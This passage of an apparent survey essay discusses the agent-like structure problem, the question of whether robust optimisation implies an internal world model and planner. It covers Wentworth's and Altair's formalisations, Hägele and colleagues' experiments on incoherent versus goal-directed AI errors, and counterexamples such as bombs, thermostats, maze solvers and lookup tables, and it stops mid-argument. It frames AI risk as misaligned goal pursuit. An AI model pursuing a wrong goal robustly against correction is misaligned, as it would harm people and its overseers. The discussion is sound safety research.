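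Part of this disagreement is about what "search" means. The critic calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while Wentworth looks for a process that takes in a goal and outputs a plan. A network could meet his description while evaluating very few candidates. *Searching for Search* (2022) says that "we don't even know what 'search' is" beyond the standard examples.

### Counting the possible systems

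Wentworth uses a counting argument to claim that training favours compact programs. A compact program needs only some of a network's parameters to have particular values. The rest can vary freely, so more parameter settings implement a compact program than a less compact one, and training is more likely to find one of those settings.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use a counting argument to conclude that AIs won't act as optimisers unless developers put considerable effort into making them do so. They argue that a language model is a dynamical system, and that the systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems. A system drawn at random would therefore almost certainly not be such an optimiser.

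The measure-zero claim depends on how exact the optimisation has to be. For example, suppose a rule repeatedly replaces a number x with ax + b, where we draw a and b at random between −1 and 1. The rule has zero probability of settling at exactly 0.5, but a positive probability of settling within 0.01 of it. Flint's definition doesn't require exactness, because the target set only has to be small.

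The two arguments are also based on counts of different systems. Wentworth compares programs that already do well in training, whereas Hägele and colleagues consider every possible system. Nearly all possible systems would be useless for any task, and training is meant to avoid them. Neither count shows which of the successful programs gradient descent will find.

### A proposed measure of agency

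Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes to measure how close a system is to an ideal agent, which combines curiosity with empowerment. Curiosity rewards the agent for seeking out situations it predicts badly. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's next actions and the state that follows, so it is high when the agent has many options and each has a predictable result.

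The measure compares two reward functions:

M(F, A) = m(s(R_F), s(R_A)).

Here R_F is the reward that the system behaves as if it were maximising, R_A is the ideal agent's reward, and m is a distance, with smaller values meaning more agency. The function s standardises both rewards, so changes that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as doubling every reward, don't affect the distance.

Kapelko doesn't apply the measure to a trained model. Doing so would require inferring R_F, and many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The choice of ideal is also doubtful. To support it, Kapelko takes six goals that would help with almost any other goal, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, and classifies each as a form of curiosity or empowerment. But an AI that cared only about making paperclips, the kind of system Yudkowsky's argument is about, might have a reward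 far from this ideal.

Kapelko also calculates how rare agentic functions are. If a function has n values between 0 and M, and each must lie within a small distance ε of the ideal, the fraction of functions that qualify is about (2ε/M)ⁿ. This is tiny, but it would be equally tiny for almost any other target function. Kapelko nonetheless expects agency to emerge readily in training, because the ideal function is smooth and networks can approximate smooth functions efficiently. That doesn't follow, because a network that could easily learn a function won't necessarily learn it when trained on something else.

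### Systematic and incoherent errors

Hägele and colleagues ran experiments on whether AI models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

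The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and no longer among the strongest models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that made models reason for longer. This is partly because those questions are harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although about as accurate. Length may not be the cause, since a model may reason for longer because its reasoning is already muddled.

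Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy. A model's incoherence can rise even as its answers become less erratic, because incoherence is variance as a share of bias² plus variance. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

Another experiment tested optimisation directly by training networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that descends towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than the ability to pursue it over many steps. However, the networks learned by copying individual steps and were never rewarded for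 correcting a run that had drifted off course. Correction can help a great deal. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number averaged. But they note that an AI acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion depends on what the researchers measured. For open-ended safety questions, they measured how much the content of a model's answers varied, but answers can vary while the aim behind them stays the same. Similarly, someone who drives to the airport from different houses makes different turns each time to reach the same destination.

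The researchers also believe that the tasks with right answers had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted, so these tasks leave out the important errors that such a mismatch causes. They worry that where a mismatch exists, it will cause most of the remaining errors as models improve, because more capable models will make fewer errors of other kinds.

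## The claim that optimisation implies planning, and what would disprove it

Researchers have stated several versions of the claim that robust steering requires a planner. A system that refutes one version may not refute another, so the wording of the claim matters as much as the examples.

### Garrabrant's question

Within agent foundations, *Agent structure problem* traces the idea to a short post that Scott Garrabrant wrote in 2019. He asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, but said he didn't know what either term should mean. He was really asking whether anyone could define them so that the answer was yes without being trivial. The answer is trivially yes, for example, if agent-like behaviour is defined as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce. He mostly thought no one could find suitable definitions, but expected the attempt to be instructive.

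Garrabrant's longer statement requires agent-like architecture, but this can be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. To illustrate causal history, suppose somebody works out the best route to the airport from every house in a city and prints the turns on cards. A driver can follow a card without planning because the person who made the cards already planned the route. Garrabrant included the third possibility to cover cases such as a program that prints every possible lookup table. One of those tables will behave like an excellent agent, but somebody has to pick it out.

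This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful. Every AI system has human engineers in its causal history, so the longer statement is already true of all of them and doesn't help predict whether a particular network will plan.

One commenter asked about the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Perhaps the wasp isn't an agent, or is part of a larger one that searched through generations of ancestral wasps. The commenter thought the claim was almost guaranteed to be true if "world model" covers anything that shares mutual information with the world and "search" covers any process that yields information about outcomes, since nothing reliably hits a specific target without information about it. Garrabrant wanted to count evolution as agent-like, but suspected that it can't get much beyond wasp-like behaviour unless it produces creatures that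 search for themselves.

### Kwa's statement and Wentworth's clarification

In 2022 Thomas Kwa wrote down a theorem John Wentworth hoped to prove. It would be a selection theorem, a term Wentworth introduced in *Selection Theorems* (2021) for results about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour.

Kwa claims that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small part of their state space, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as some quantity increases, perhaps the size of the model or its optimisation power. Unlike Garrabrant, Kwa requires the planner to be inside the system, but he allows rare exceptions.

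He offered $5,000 to anyone who found a precise version and proved it before Wentworth did. A disproof would also qualify if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement. Partial contributions would earn part of the money, and the prize would fall to zero over about a year.

Other people then asked Wentworth to judge prizes they were offering. He expected most entrants to solve the wrong problem, so he explained which problem he meant in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). After a comment from a reader, Thane Ruthenis, he noticed that Kwa's premise had left out robustness, which Wentworth had always taken for granted. The corrected premise is that the system *robustly* steers distant parts of the world.

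Wentworth still defined search as a process that turns goals into plans, but now required the process to be a separable part of the system. The goal goes in, the plan comes out, and nothing else significant passes between this part and the rest. The goal and the plan form a Markov blanket, meaning that once we know them, what happens inside the search process carries no further information about anything outside it. Random noise, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the system's memory, doesn't matter because it brings no information with it.

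The world model must be separable too. It takes in observations, answers queries from the search process, and contains the things that goals refer to. Wentworth left open what the queries look like. His two descriptions also aren't quite consistent, because a search process that sends queries exchanges more with the rest of the system than a goal and a plan.

A satnav roughly separates modelling from planning. Its map changes when a road closes, its route finder uses the map to plan a route to a given destination, and an engineer could replace the route finder without changing the map. Alex Flint doubted that all planners need this separation. He sketched a program that repeatedly samples a possible model of the world, adjusts its plan slightly to suit that model, and then discards the model, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. He argued that, given enough time, this program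 should arrive at the same plan as a planner with separate parts, without ever storing an overall picture of the world. It would generally need more computation, so he thought it would be very interesting if someone could show that the most efficient planners must keep modelling and planning separate.

Ruthenis explained in the comments why he expected some version of the claim to hold. He argued that to control something far away, a system has to control the chain of causes leading to it and cancel out everything else that affects it. In his view, both tasks require predicting those effects and acting in advance, and whatever does the predicting is a world model by definition. If the system also keeps meeting unfamiliar threats, it needs an efficient way to find new responses, and search provides one.

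Control doesn't always imply prediction, because a thermostat cancels out the weather without predicting it. But a thermostat acts on the room around it and soon registers the result. If the heating took a day to have any effect, the thermostat would keep switching it on and off at the wrong times, and a forecast would help a great deal. This is a reason to require that the target be far away. Ruthenis also wanted the system to face opposition, and suggested imagining a thermostat that could keep a room warm while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it.

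### Altair's scheme

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* tries to replace these phrases with mathematical objects. At each step, an environment gives a policy an observation, the policy updates its memory and chooses an action, and the action helps determine the environment's next state. The policy receives only the observations, but its performance depends on the environment's full state. Separating the policy from the environment is a simplification, since a real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world.

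The environment class is the set of environments in which we test each policy. It has to be varied, or a policy may succeed by using a simple trick. For example, if every environment is a maze without loops, a policy that always follows the left-hand wall will escape all of them.

The policy class has to include lookup tables, ideal planners and programs that nobody yet understands, such as many trained networks. We have to describe each policy by its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

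Performance is a single number for how well a policy has done across all the environments by time t. Altair thinks expected utility is the most natural choice, and he would give environments with shorter descriptions a higher probability. Using expected utility doesn't assume what he hopes to prove, because a policy can bring about high utility without calculating it. He suspects that a ranking of states alone might be enough, but it isn't clear how to use one to compare whole collections of histories.

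We then discard every policy that performs too far below the ideal, or whose description is longer than some cap l. The cap removes lookup tables. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* explains that these keep growing as they gain entries, even when efficiently compressed. The cap can't be lower than the length of the shortest agent, or it would remove every agent too. Altair also considers adding new environments until any given table has no entry for the inputs it receives.

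Each policy π also has a degree of agent structure, s(π), which we can set to 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. Wentworth's idea of an agent has a world model and a planning module. Altair's working idea adds a representation of the agent's values, which selects among the outcomes that the world model predicts.

If ε is the largest permitted gap between a policy's performance and the ideal, Altair hopes to find a function g such that every surviving policy satisfies

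s(π) ≥ g(ε, t, l),

where g approaches 1 as ε shrinks to zero, t grows without limit and l comes down to the length of the shortest agent. Somebody who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then work out the least agent structure it must have. Without the condition on the limit, the inequality would be worthless, because g could simply be 0 everywhere.

Such a limit may not exist, because the result can depend on how fast the different quantities change. If g were 1/(1 + εt), for example, a policy that stayed within 0.001 of the ideal for 100 steps would have a guaranteed structure of 0.91, but with the same gap over 100,000 steps, the guarantee would fall to 0.01. As t grows, g would approach 1 if ε shrank quickly enough and 0 if it shrank too slowly. Altair allows that the true result might hold only when the limits are taken in a particular order.

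He also says that his scheme is "still not a conjecture". A conjecture is either true or false, and his scheme can't be either until somebody fills in the definitions. For example, he specifies that s takes a policy and returns a number, but not how to calculate the number. This is the largest gap, since filling it means deciding what an agent is. One suggestion from online discussion is to write a model agent as a program and count the bits of changes needed to turn it into the policy being studied, though someone would still have to choose the model agent.

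Altair hopes that a theorem will settle how to define agents, much as Shannon's derivation persuaded people to accept his measure of information. If a theorem showed that a natural criterion of robust optimisation requires one particular structure, that would be a good reason to define agents by that structure. He writes in *Agent foundations*, an essay on the field's methods, that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to use.

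### What would count as a disproof

Wentworth gives no credit for theorems about behavioural equivalence, which show only that a system acts *as if* it had some internal structure. He puts the good regulator theorem in this category, along with the coherence theorems, which concern when behaviour is consistent with maximising a utility function. A lookup table copied from a planner's choices acts as if it were planning, so such a theorem can't distinguish the table from the planner.

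He expected attempted disproofs to go wrong in a different way, by relying on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Garrabrant had also worried about the theorem. If some checkable feature of code picked out exactly the programs that behave in a certain way, then checking the code would decide the behaviour, which is impossible in general.

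But this rules out only an exact match over all possible programs. The claim runs only from behaviour to structure, and it can allow exceptions. Wentworth's own answer was that real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs, and that Rice's theorem applies only to a rather special wording of the claim.

He therefore sets a higher standard for a disproof than for a proof. A proof may use any one mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all of them. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved for one formal system by a method that plainly carries over to others with enough arithmetic.

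A disproof must also hold in environments as orderly as ours, where causes act locally, signals travel at a finite speed and the laws of physics are the same everywhere. If it could use any environment at all, the same kind of argument would "prove" that learning is impossible. An arbitrary rule with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion cases, and a learner can't work out the rest from the ones it has seen. People can learn because the rules they meet in practice have patterns.

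The double standard follows from Wentworth's claim that some realistic version of the claim is true. Proving this takes only one such version, whereas disproving it means ruling out all of them. His standard for a proof is also high. He would reject a theorem that assumes an environment with no hidden information, or one with few enough states to list, and the framework has to be able to describe neural networks and living things.

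Flint asked whether a single system that steered distant things into a small target without a world model or planning would disprove the claim. Wentworth replied that it could in principle, but he wouldn't be surprised if he looked at such a system and concluded that he had described the problem badly, for example because the system worked only in very special conditions or was very unlikely to arise by itself. He wanted an argument that nothing "basically like the claim" is true. A physical counterexample would at least show that the result didn't depend on a particular choice of mathematics.

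### Exceptions and added conditions

A single robustly steering system without a planner would refute the claim that *every* such system contains one. It would not refute Kwa's version, which requires only that the probability of a planner approach 1 and so allows any number of exceptions. Suppose that among the successful programs of size n, 2ⁿ plan and 2^(n/2) don't. At n = 20, about a thousand don't plan, roughly one in a thousand. At n = 40, about a million don't plan, but they are only about one in a million. Refuting Kwa's version would require showing that the share of exceptions doesn't approach zero.

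That share depends on how we weight the possible systems. Flint imagined a computer that waits a day and then runs a script to take over other machines. Eigil Rischel, another commenter, objected that hardly any possible states of a computer include such a script, so the system should include the programmer, who has a world model. Flint answered that hardly any arrangements of atoms include a programmer either, and that the script is far simpler and so more likely to appear by chance. Both appealed to probability without agreeing on a distribution. For AI, the relevant distribution is over the networks that training produces.

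Altair's inequality must hold for every policy that passes his filters, so a single policy could rule out the limit he hopes for. That policy would need to have no agent structure, be no longer than the shortest agent, and come arbitrarily close to ideal performance over time. The falling cap on length would eventually remove any longer policy.

Defenders of the claim can also respond to a counterexample by adding a condition. Wentworth considers this "totally fair game", though he admits that deciding whether a condition is too restrictive is very subjective. He thinks a judge should explain the decision.

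Most theorems have conditions, and people often discover them through counterexamples. The angles of a triangle drawn on a globe don't add up to 180 degrees, which shows that the usual theorem requires a flat surface, but it still holds on flat surfaces. Robustness is a reasonable condition of this kind, and Wentworth intended it from the start. We can test for it by disturbing a system, whatever is inside. Adam Jermyn, commenting on Wentworth's post, suggested requiring that a system's actions depend on the situation it starts in, which we can also check from the outside. This would exclude a bomb, because it does the same thing everywhere.

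The claim risks becoming one that no system could disprove. Wentworth's answer to Flint comes close to this, since he expected that he might blame the problem description. Adding a condition can also make the claim circular. If we consider only systems that can invent a response to any attack, however new, we have nearly described planning already. One participant in the discussion of Garrabrant's question remarked that every step towards making his theorem specific also brought it closer to "X=X".

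The claim also becomes harder to disprove if "planning" is defined more broadly. Jermyn was willing to say that natural selection "kind of" has a world model and a short-sighted planning process, but he thought the description needed so many caveats that these might be the wrong concepts. If a process spread over millions of organisms and years counts as planning, it is hard to think of an effective process that doesn't.

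A new condition improves the claim if we can check it without looking inside the system and if it still covers systems that might turn out to have no planner, because the claim can then still be disproved. If our only reason for thinking that a system meets the condition is that it plans, the condition makes the claim empty. Every condition also limits the theorem's practical use, because testers can apply it only to AI systems that they know meet the condition. Kwa's terms for the bounty dealt with part of this problem by requiring anyone who disproved the claim to prove a weaker one as well, so the repaired version would have been written down.

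### The problem in late 2026

Under its terms, the bounty would have expired in about 2023. Kwa announced no winner in posts up to September 2026. Nobody has proved or disproved a general version of the claim, and LessWrong's topic page *Agent structure problem* still presented it as an open question when the page was last edited in March 2026.

Winter Cross, a research fellow at Dovetail, gives one partial result in *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, inferring a structural feature of a policy from its robustness. Cross considers a series of ever larger environments and, for each one, adds up a policy's chances of success over all starting states and goals. The faster this total grows, the more robust the policy is. A finite lookup table needs a default action for anything it doesn't list. As the environments grow, nearly all the new cases are unlisted, so in the long run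 the table's total grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action.

Any policy that is more robust than every such one-action policy therefore can't be a finite lookup table. Cross models policies as machines with a finite number of internal states, which read in the goal and the history so far and end on an action. The machine of a sufficiently robust policy must contain at least two separate loops that lead to different actions, because infinitely many inputs have to end in each action. The proof does infer structure from behaviour, but very little structure. A machine that looks only at the last symbol of its input, and takes one action for 0 and another for 1, already has two such loops. The post describes this feature as a long way from agency. The environments in the proof also have no hidden state, so the result wouldn't count as a solution by Wentworth's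 standard even if the structure were richer.

Other work mainly addresses whether capable agents need world models, rather than whether they plan. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, notes that classical control theory shows only that a world model is *sufficient* for the best possible behaviour, which leaves open whether another design could do as well without one. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that good average performance under uncertainty requires a world model and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random.

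Altair wrote in 2024 that he would find a disproof "equally exciting". Dovetail, the research group he leads with Alfred Harwood, explains what either answer would mean for safety on its page *Agent structure problem*. If the claim is mostly true, developers could use a model's performance, which they already measure in training, to put a lower limit on how agent-like it is. If the claim is false, some systems could perform reliably in a wide range of environments without being agents at all. Dovetail regards such systems as less dangerous, and hopes that understanding them formally would give people the confidence to build them. It would also reduce the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to build a safe system instead of a more dangerous one.

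A disproof would be no use to engineers if its example were too large to build, but a compact design they could copy might be very useful. They would also need a way to make training produce that design, because proving that a capable system can work without a planner doesn't show that training is likely to lead to one. Like Demski's plant-like system, a system with that design could still be badly misaligned.

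## Proposed counterexamples, from black holes to lookup tables

Most of the proposed counterexamples come from the comments under Wentworth's post on the agent-like structure problem. Alex Flint brainstormed several of them and said they didn't really rule the claim out. They are still useful because each meets some parts of the claim's premise and fails others. For each case, we need to know whether the target is small, whether the steering is robust and whether it reaches things far away. We also need to know whether the system contains a world model or a search process, and whether somebody else did the planning earlier.

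### Steering by force

The commenter Shmi pointed out that a black hole steers distant parts of the world into a small region, but it is mostly vacuum, so it can't contain a world model.

The example is weaker than it looks, because a black hole reliably captures only things that are already close. From far away, it pulls no harder than any other object of the same mass. If a black hole with the Sun's mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would stay in its orbit. A passing comet would almost always swing round the hole and leave, because the hole would be only about 6 kilometres across.

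The target isn't clearly small either. Three numbers (mass, charge and spin) fully describe a settled black hole from the outside, but physicists assign it more entropy than anything else of its size could have. It therefore looks like a strong or weak optimiser depending on how we count its states, as does the metal bar that settles to an even temperature.

Flint's first example was a nuclear bomb, which reliably changes many distant objects. He doubted that the result was a small target. Eigil Rischel agreed, because "high entropy" basically means that an outcome covers a large part of the state space. This reply works if we count arrangements of atoms, but not if we use a coarser description. Suppose we describe a town only by which of its 20 buildings are standing. There are about a million possible patterns, and the bomb turns every one into the pattern with nothing standing. If the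 patterns are equally likely beforehand, that is 20 bits of optimisation.

Adam Jermyn's better reply was that the bomb succeeds only because almost nothing can withstand so much energy, much as a person can easily overcome a few ants. He therefore wanted a system's actions to depend on its starting situation, which would exclude the bomb. It wouldn't be enough to reply that engineers planned the bomb and somebody chose where to drop it, because unplanned events such as supernovae also wreck their surroundings.

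Another commenter, tailcalled, took the bomb as a sign that accounts of optimisation leave out energy. On this view, a process needs enough energy to control something, and a bomb releases a large amount of it into its surroundings. He thought the idea might also apply to economies with "Dutch disease", where money from one booming export, such as oil, crowds out other industries.

Flint agreed that something was missing. If we connected real sensors and motors to a very general planning program, such as an approximation of AIXI (a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable account of its environment), the program would be far too slow to do anything interesting. Planning is therefore not enough for steering, whether or not steering requires it.

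A later essay, *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, criticises the usual practice of describing agents only by the information that flows in and out. In a video of moving cubes, for example, scratches and lighting may account for more of the information than the cubes' motion does, even though a scratch involves hardly any mass. A reader objected that most energy doesn't matter to an agent either. The oceans, for instance, hold a vast amount of heat, but nearly all of it is unavailable for doing work.

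This discussion suggests that we can tell overwhelming force apart from steering that uses information by asking how well a system would have done if it had taken the same actions in every situation. The bomb would have done just as well. The friend who drives to the airport from any of four houses would have reached it from at most one of them, so most of his success depends on responding to where he is. Many systems combine force and steering. A guided missile, for example, uses a little information to direct a lot of energy.

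This test rules out bombs and supernovae, but it can't identify planners, because a system can also respond to its situation by following a simple rule.

### Attacks that work until somebody responds

Flint's next example was a pathogen that spreads through a large population and leaves everybody coughing. A virus doesn't plan, although he granted that somebody who plans might have built it. But many viruses arose without a designer, so earlier planning can't always explain what a virus does.

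Jermyn answered that a pathogen that doesn't evolve can't steer robustly, because people build up immunity and invent vaccines. If it does evolve, the case becomes one of natural selection. The first half of this answer depends on which disturbances count. Smallpox was robust to ordinary immunity, since it kept infecting people for many centuries, but not to the worldwide vaccination campaign that eradicated it.

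Flint's automated computer attack is a similar example, in which a script takes over other machines by exploiting a flaw in their software. From the outside, the computer running the script seems to be doing the steering, but it contains no world model or planning routine. Jermyn replied that the attack works only until somebody repairs the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another one. This reply succeeds against any fixed script. A script that stored many attacks would survive more repairs, but it would still run out of attacks that work.

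Rischel's reply, that we should count the programmer as part of the system, also works here, because the programmer planned the attack. But if the planning happened in the programmer's head, someone inspecting the computer would find no planner in it, even though the machine may do a great deal of damage. Jermyn's reply implies that the damage would be limited, because a machine with no planner can't respond when its one method fails.

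### Fixed rules that respond to the situation

Unlike the bomb, a thermostat passes the test, because its behaviour depends on the temperature. Its target is small (say, a room within a degree of 20°C), and it keeps the room in that range in most weather without forecasting anything or comparing options.

Distance is a poor reason for excluding the thermostat, because it is arguable whether a thermostat acts on distant things. The usual reply is that it acts only on the room around it, while Wentworth's claim concerns distant things. But Wentworth counts a bacterium's own future state as far away, and by that standard a thermostat also acts far away, since it controls next Tuesday's temperature. One could object that today's heating will have worn off by Tuesday, so the thermostat only ever acts on the room as it is at the time.

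Robustness is a better one. If an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it will cool the room whenever the room is cold, because it cannot detect that its switch now has the opposite effect. Thane Ruthenis argued that the system and its target must be fully exposed to the world. If something such as an event horizon shielded them from nearly all outside influences, a few simple rules could deal with whatever still got in. His example of a thermostat facing a hostile civilisation is the opposite extreme, and an ordinary thermostat would soon fail there.

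Robotics theory helps to explain why simple rules can work with so little internal state. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues distinguish between keeping track of the world and acting in it. They model a robot's internal system as a state that changes with each observation and a policy that maps this state to an action. The robot needs to tell two histories apart only if they call for different actions, now or later. A thermostat needs just 1 bit, which records whether the room is too cold.

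Sakcak and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every policy has a unique smallest internal system capable of carrying it out. This system may be much too small to predict what the robot will observe next. However, the theorem is about carrying out an existing policy, and they treat what a robot needs to compute one as a separate problem. A small internal system may therefore only mean that a designer worked out the policy in advance.

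The wall-following maze solver, which Altair mentions briefly in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, is a stronger case than the thermostat. Suppose a walker can sense whether the way is open to the left, straight ahead and to the right. It goes left if it can, otherwise straight on, otherwise right, and it turns round at a dead end. Three yes-or-no readings have eight combinations, so the whole policy fits in a table with eight rows.

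In a maze without loops, the corridors branch like a tree. The walker goes down each branch and back, so it reaches the exit after using each passage at most twice. The eight rows don't describe any particular maze, yet the rule works in every maze of this kind, however large, even if somebody moves the walker to another spot.

Altair replies that we have to test policies in more varied environments. Once a maze has loops, the walker may circle one block of walls forever. But allowing loops doesn't force a solver to plan. Trémaux's algorithm, a nineteenth-century method, solves any finite maze. The walker marks each passage as it goes through, turns back when a new passage brings it to a junction it has already visited, and otherwise takes the passage with the fewest marks, never using one more than twice. The marks record where it has been, but it never predicts where a passage leads or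 compares one route with another. We might call this search in the everyday sense, but it isn't planning as defined here, because it produces no plan before the walking starts.

Fixed rules therefore refute the universal claim for mazes, if the walker only has to get out. A stricter measure of performance might still favour planners. Altair acknowledges that he hasn't said how hard his measure should be, and that only the most agent-like policies might have a chance of meeting a very hard one. Suppose a maze has 1,000 passages and the exit is ten passages away. A wall follower might go through nearly 2,000 passages to find it, while somebody with a map would go through ten. But in a maze that nobody has seen before, the planner has no map either, so its advantage is much smaller.

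### Selection without foresight

For his fourth example, Flint imagined an animal species that spreads from one place and changes the environments it colonises, as beavers do when they dam streams. He treated all the generations that underwent natural selection before the species spread as the system doing the steering. The individual animals are then like messages or missiles that it sends out. The steering is slow, but it reaches across continents and recovers from many disturbances.

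Natural selection matters more as a case than the bomb or the computer script because no earlier planner lies behind it. The dispute is about whether natural selection is itself a planner. An animal's DNA is adapted to its world, so it carries information about that world, and selection favours some options over others. Jermyn found this example the most confusing of the four.

By Wentworth's definitions, though, natural selection has neither of the required parts. It has no part that could be given a different goal, and none that makes predictions. Variants are tested in the world itself, and those that fail leave fewer descendants.

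If we accept those definitions, the example looks like a counterexample, but it's uncertain whether natural selection meets the premise, because that depends on what we take its target to be. "Dammed streams" is a result that one lineage happened to produce, and choosing it afterwards is the kind of cheating that Yudkowsky's rule about short descriptions is meant to prevent. "Surviving descendants" is a fairer choice, but most species that ever lived are extinct. Natural selection works well when conditions change over many generations and badly when they change suddenly, as after an asteroid impact.

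Flint then designed an artificial version with an explicit target. A central computer sends out robots that each follow a simple policy, such as going to a certain place, collecting a resource and building a simple structure. No robot has a world model or makes plans. Each day the computer deploys more robots like the ones that did best the day before, perhaps judged by how much of the resource they collected. Flint thought that if there was a world model or planning process here, it was spread across the computer, the robots and the world.

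The fleet seems to have a search process but no world model. The computer has a goal, which an engineer could change, and it returns policies that score well on it. That is much of what Wentworth means by search. But the computer can't evaluate a policy without sending out a robot to try it, so the search isn't a separate part that exchanges only a goal and a plan with everything else.

Flint next supposed that somebody wants the fleet to improve faster. The robots now send back video, which the computer uses to train a predictor that estimates the outcome of a given policy. The computer then searches for policies with good predicted outcomes and deploys them. This version has a clear world model (the predictor) and a clear planning process (the search over policies).

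Prediction can make the search much faster. Suppose the computer draws policies at random and can try 1,000 robots a day. The best policy it finds each day scores about 10 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. If an accurate predictor could evaluate a million policies overnight, the best would score about 20 bits. Real trials would need 1,000 days to find one that good. Daily selection does better than random drawing because it builds on earlier winners, but a computer with a predictor can do that too.

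Engineers added the model and the planner here to speed up a process that already worked without them. If the fleet only has to succeed eventually, the first version is a serious candidate for a counterexample. If the deadline is tight or the fleet can tolerate few failed trials, the second version has an obvious advantage. Flint suspected that an explicit model with an explicit search over it is one way to organise information for action, and that not all natural processes would use it. Nobody has shown how fast a process would have to be to require such a model and search, or whether any speed would require them.

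### Modelling and planning in one process

Flint's program that mixes modelling with planning is aimed at the requirement that the two be separate parts. He began with an agent that keeps them separate, and assumed that each works by gradient descent, which improves something by many small adjustments. The mixed program replaces that agent with these steps:

1. Start with any plan.
2. Sample N possible models of the world.
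3. Score each model by the modelling objective, which measures how well it fits the evidence.
4. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each of the N models, giving more weight to the models with higher scores.
5. Discard the models and go back to step 2.

If a is the plan, U(a, mᵢ) is how well it does in model mᵢ, wᵢ is that model's weight and η is a small step size, each round changes the plan to

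a + η Σ wᵢ ∂U(a, mᵢ)/∂a.

Suppose an agent is meeting a friend on a straight road and has to decide where to wait. The evidence gives a 25% chance that she will arrive at the 0-kilometre mark and a 75% chance of the 4-kilometre mark, and the penalty for a wrong guess is the square of its distance from her. An agent with separate parts would store the two probabilities, calculate the weighted average and wait at 3 kilometres. Flint's agent might start at 0 and move one-fifth of the remaining distance towards 3 in each round, given a step size of 0.1 and both models in every sample. After twenty rounds it is at 2.97 kilometres, without ever having stored the statement that the friend is more likely to be at the far end.

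Flint relied on proofs that this kind of gradient descent converges. These proofs guarantee the best plan only for well-behaved problems like this one. On more complicated problems, gradient descent can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. But the original agent also plans by gradient descent, so it has the same weakness.

A reader called Q Home asked whether the program was still modelling the world separately from planning, since it has to find good models somehow. This is a fair objection to calling the example a system *without* a world model, because each sampled model briefly exists and predicts the results of actions, and the program needs the evidence to score models. The example is evidence only against the stronger requirement that we could find one part of the machine that holds its beliefs and another that does its planning. Someone with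 only the machine code might find the two very hard to separate, and Flint thought he could make this even harder.

In his answer to Q Home, Flint said that every neatly separated agent has an equally good counterpart that isn't separated, so the best agents can't all be separated. That holds if "equally good" refers only to the final plan, but the unseparated agent generally needs more computation. For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible models and checking one against the evidence takes a million operations. A separate modeller checks each model once, for a total of a billion operations, and keeps the scores. If the unseparated agent samples ten models in each of 10,000 rounds and checks them afresh every time, it needs 100 billion operations. It also has to repeat the work whenever the goal changes.

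The obvious way to save this effort is to store the scores, but a stored list of each model's probability is itself an overall world model. This makes it plausible that efficiency favours separating modelling from planning. Whether the most efficient version must separate them is still an open question, because there may be more efficient ways to mix the two that nobody has thought of.

### Lookup tables

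We can make a lookup table from any planner that runs for a fixed time and never acts at random. The table lists what the planner would do after every possible sequence of observations. It steers exactly as the planner does, but without predicting or comparing anything. As a mathematical object, it is a counterexample to the claim that every system that steers robustly contains a planner.

The problem with a lookup table is that it grows exponentially with the number of steps, while a planner's program can stay the same size. If each observation is a yes or a no, there are two possible histories after one step, four after two and about a billion (2³⁰) after thirty, and the table needs a row for each. For 300 steps it would need about 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

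In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood works out how short a lookup table can be. He considers a black box that seems to compute some function. We know how long its program is but can't read it, so we can only feed it inputs and check the outputs. Harwood calls the program a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and output and searches through them for the answer. The representations can be compressed codes, as long as there is one for each entry.

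Suppose the table has m entries, half of them inputs and half outputs, and that string i appears nᵢ times among them. To avoid wasting space on gaps between entries, the codes must be readable when run together. A standard result in coding theory, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, limits how short such codes can be:

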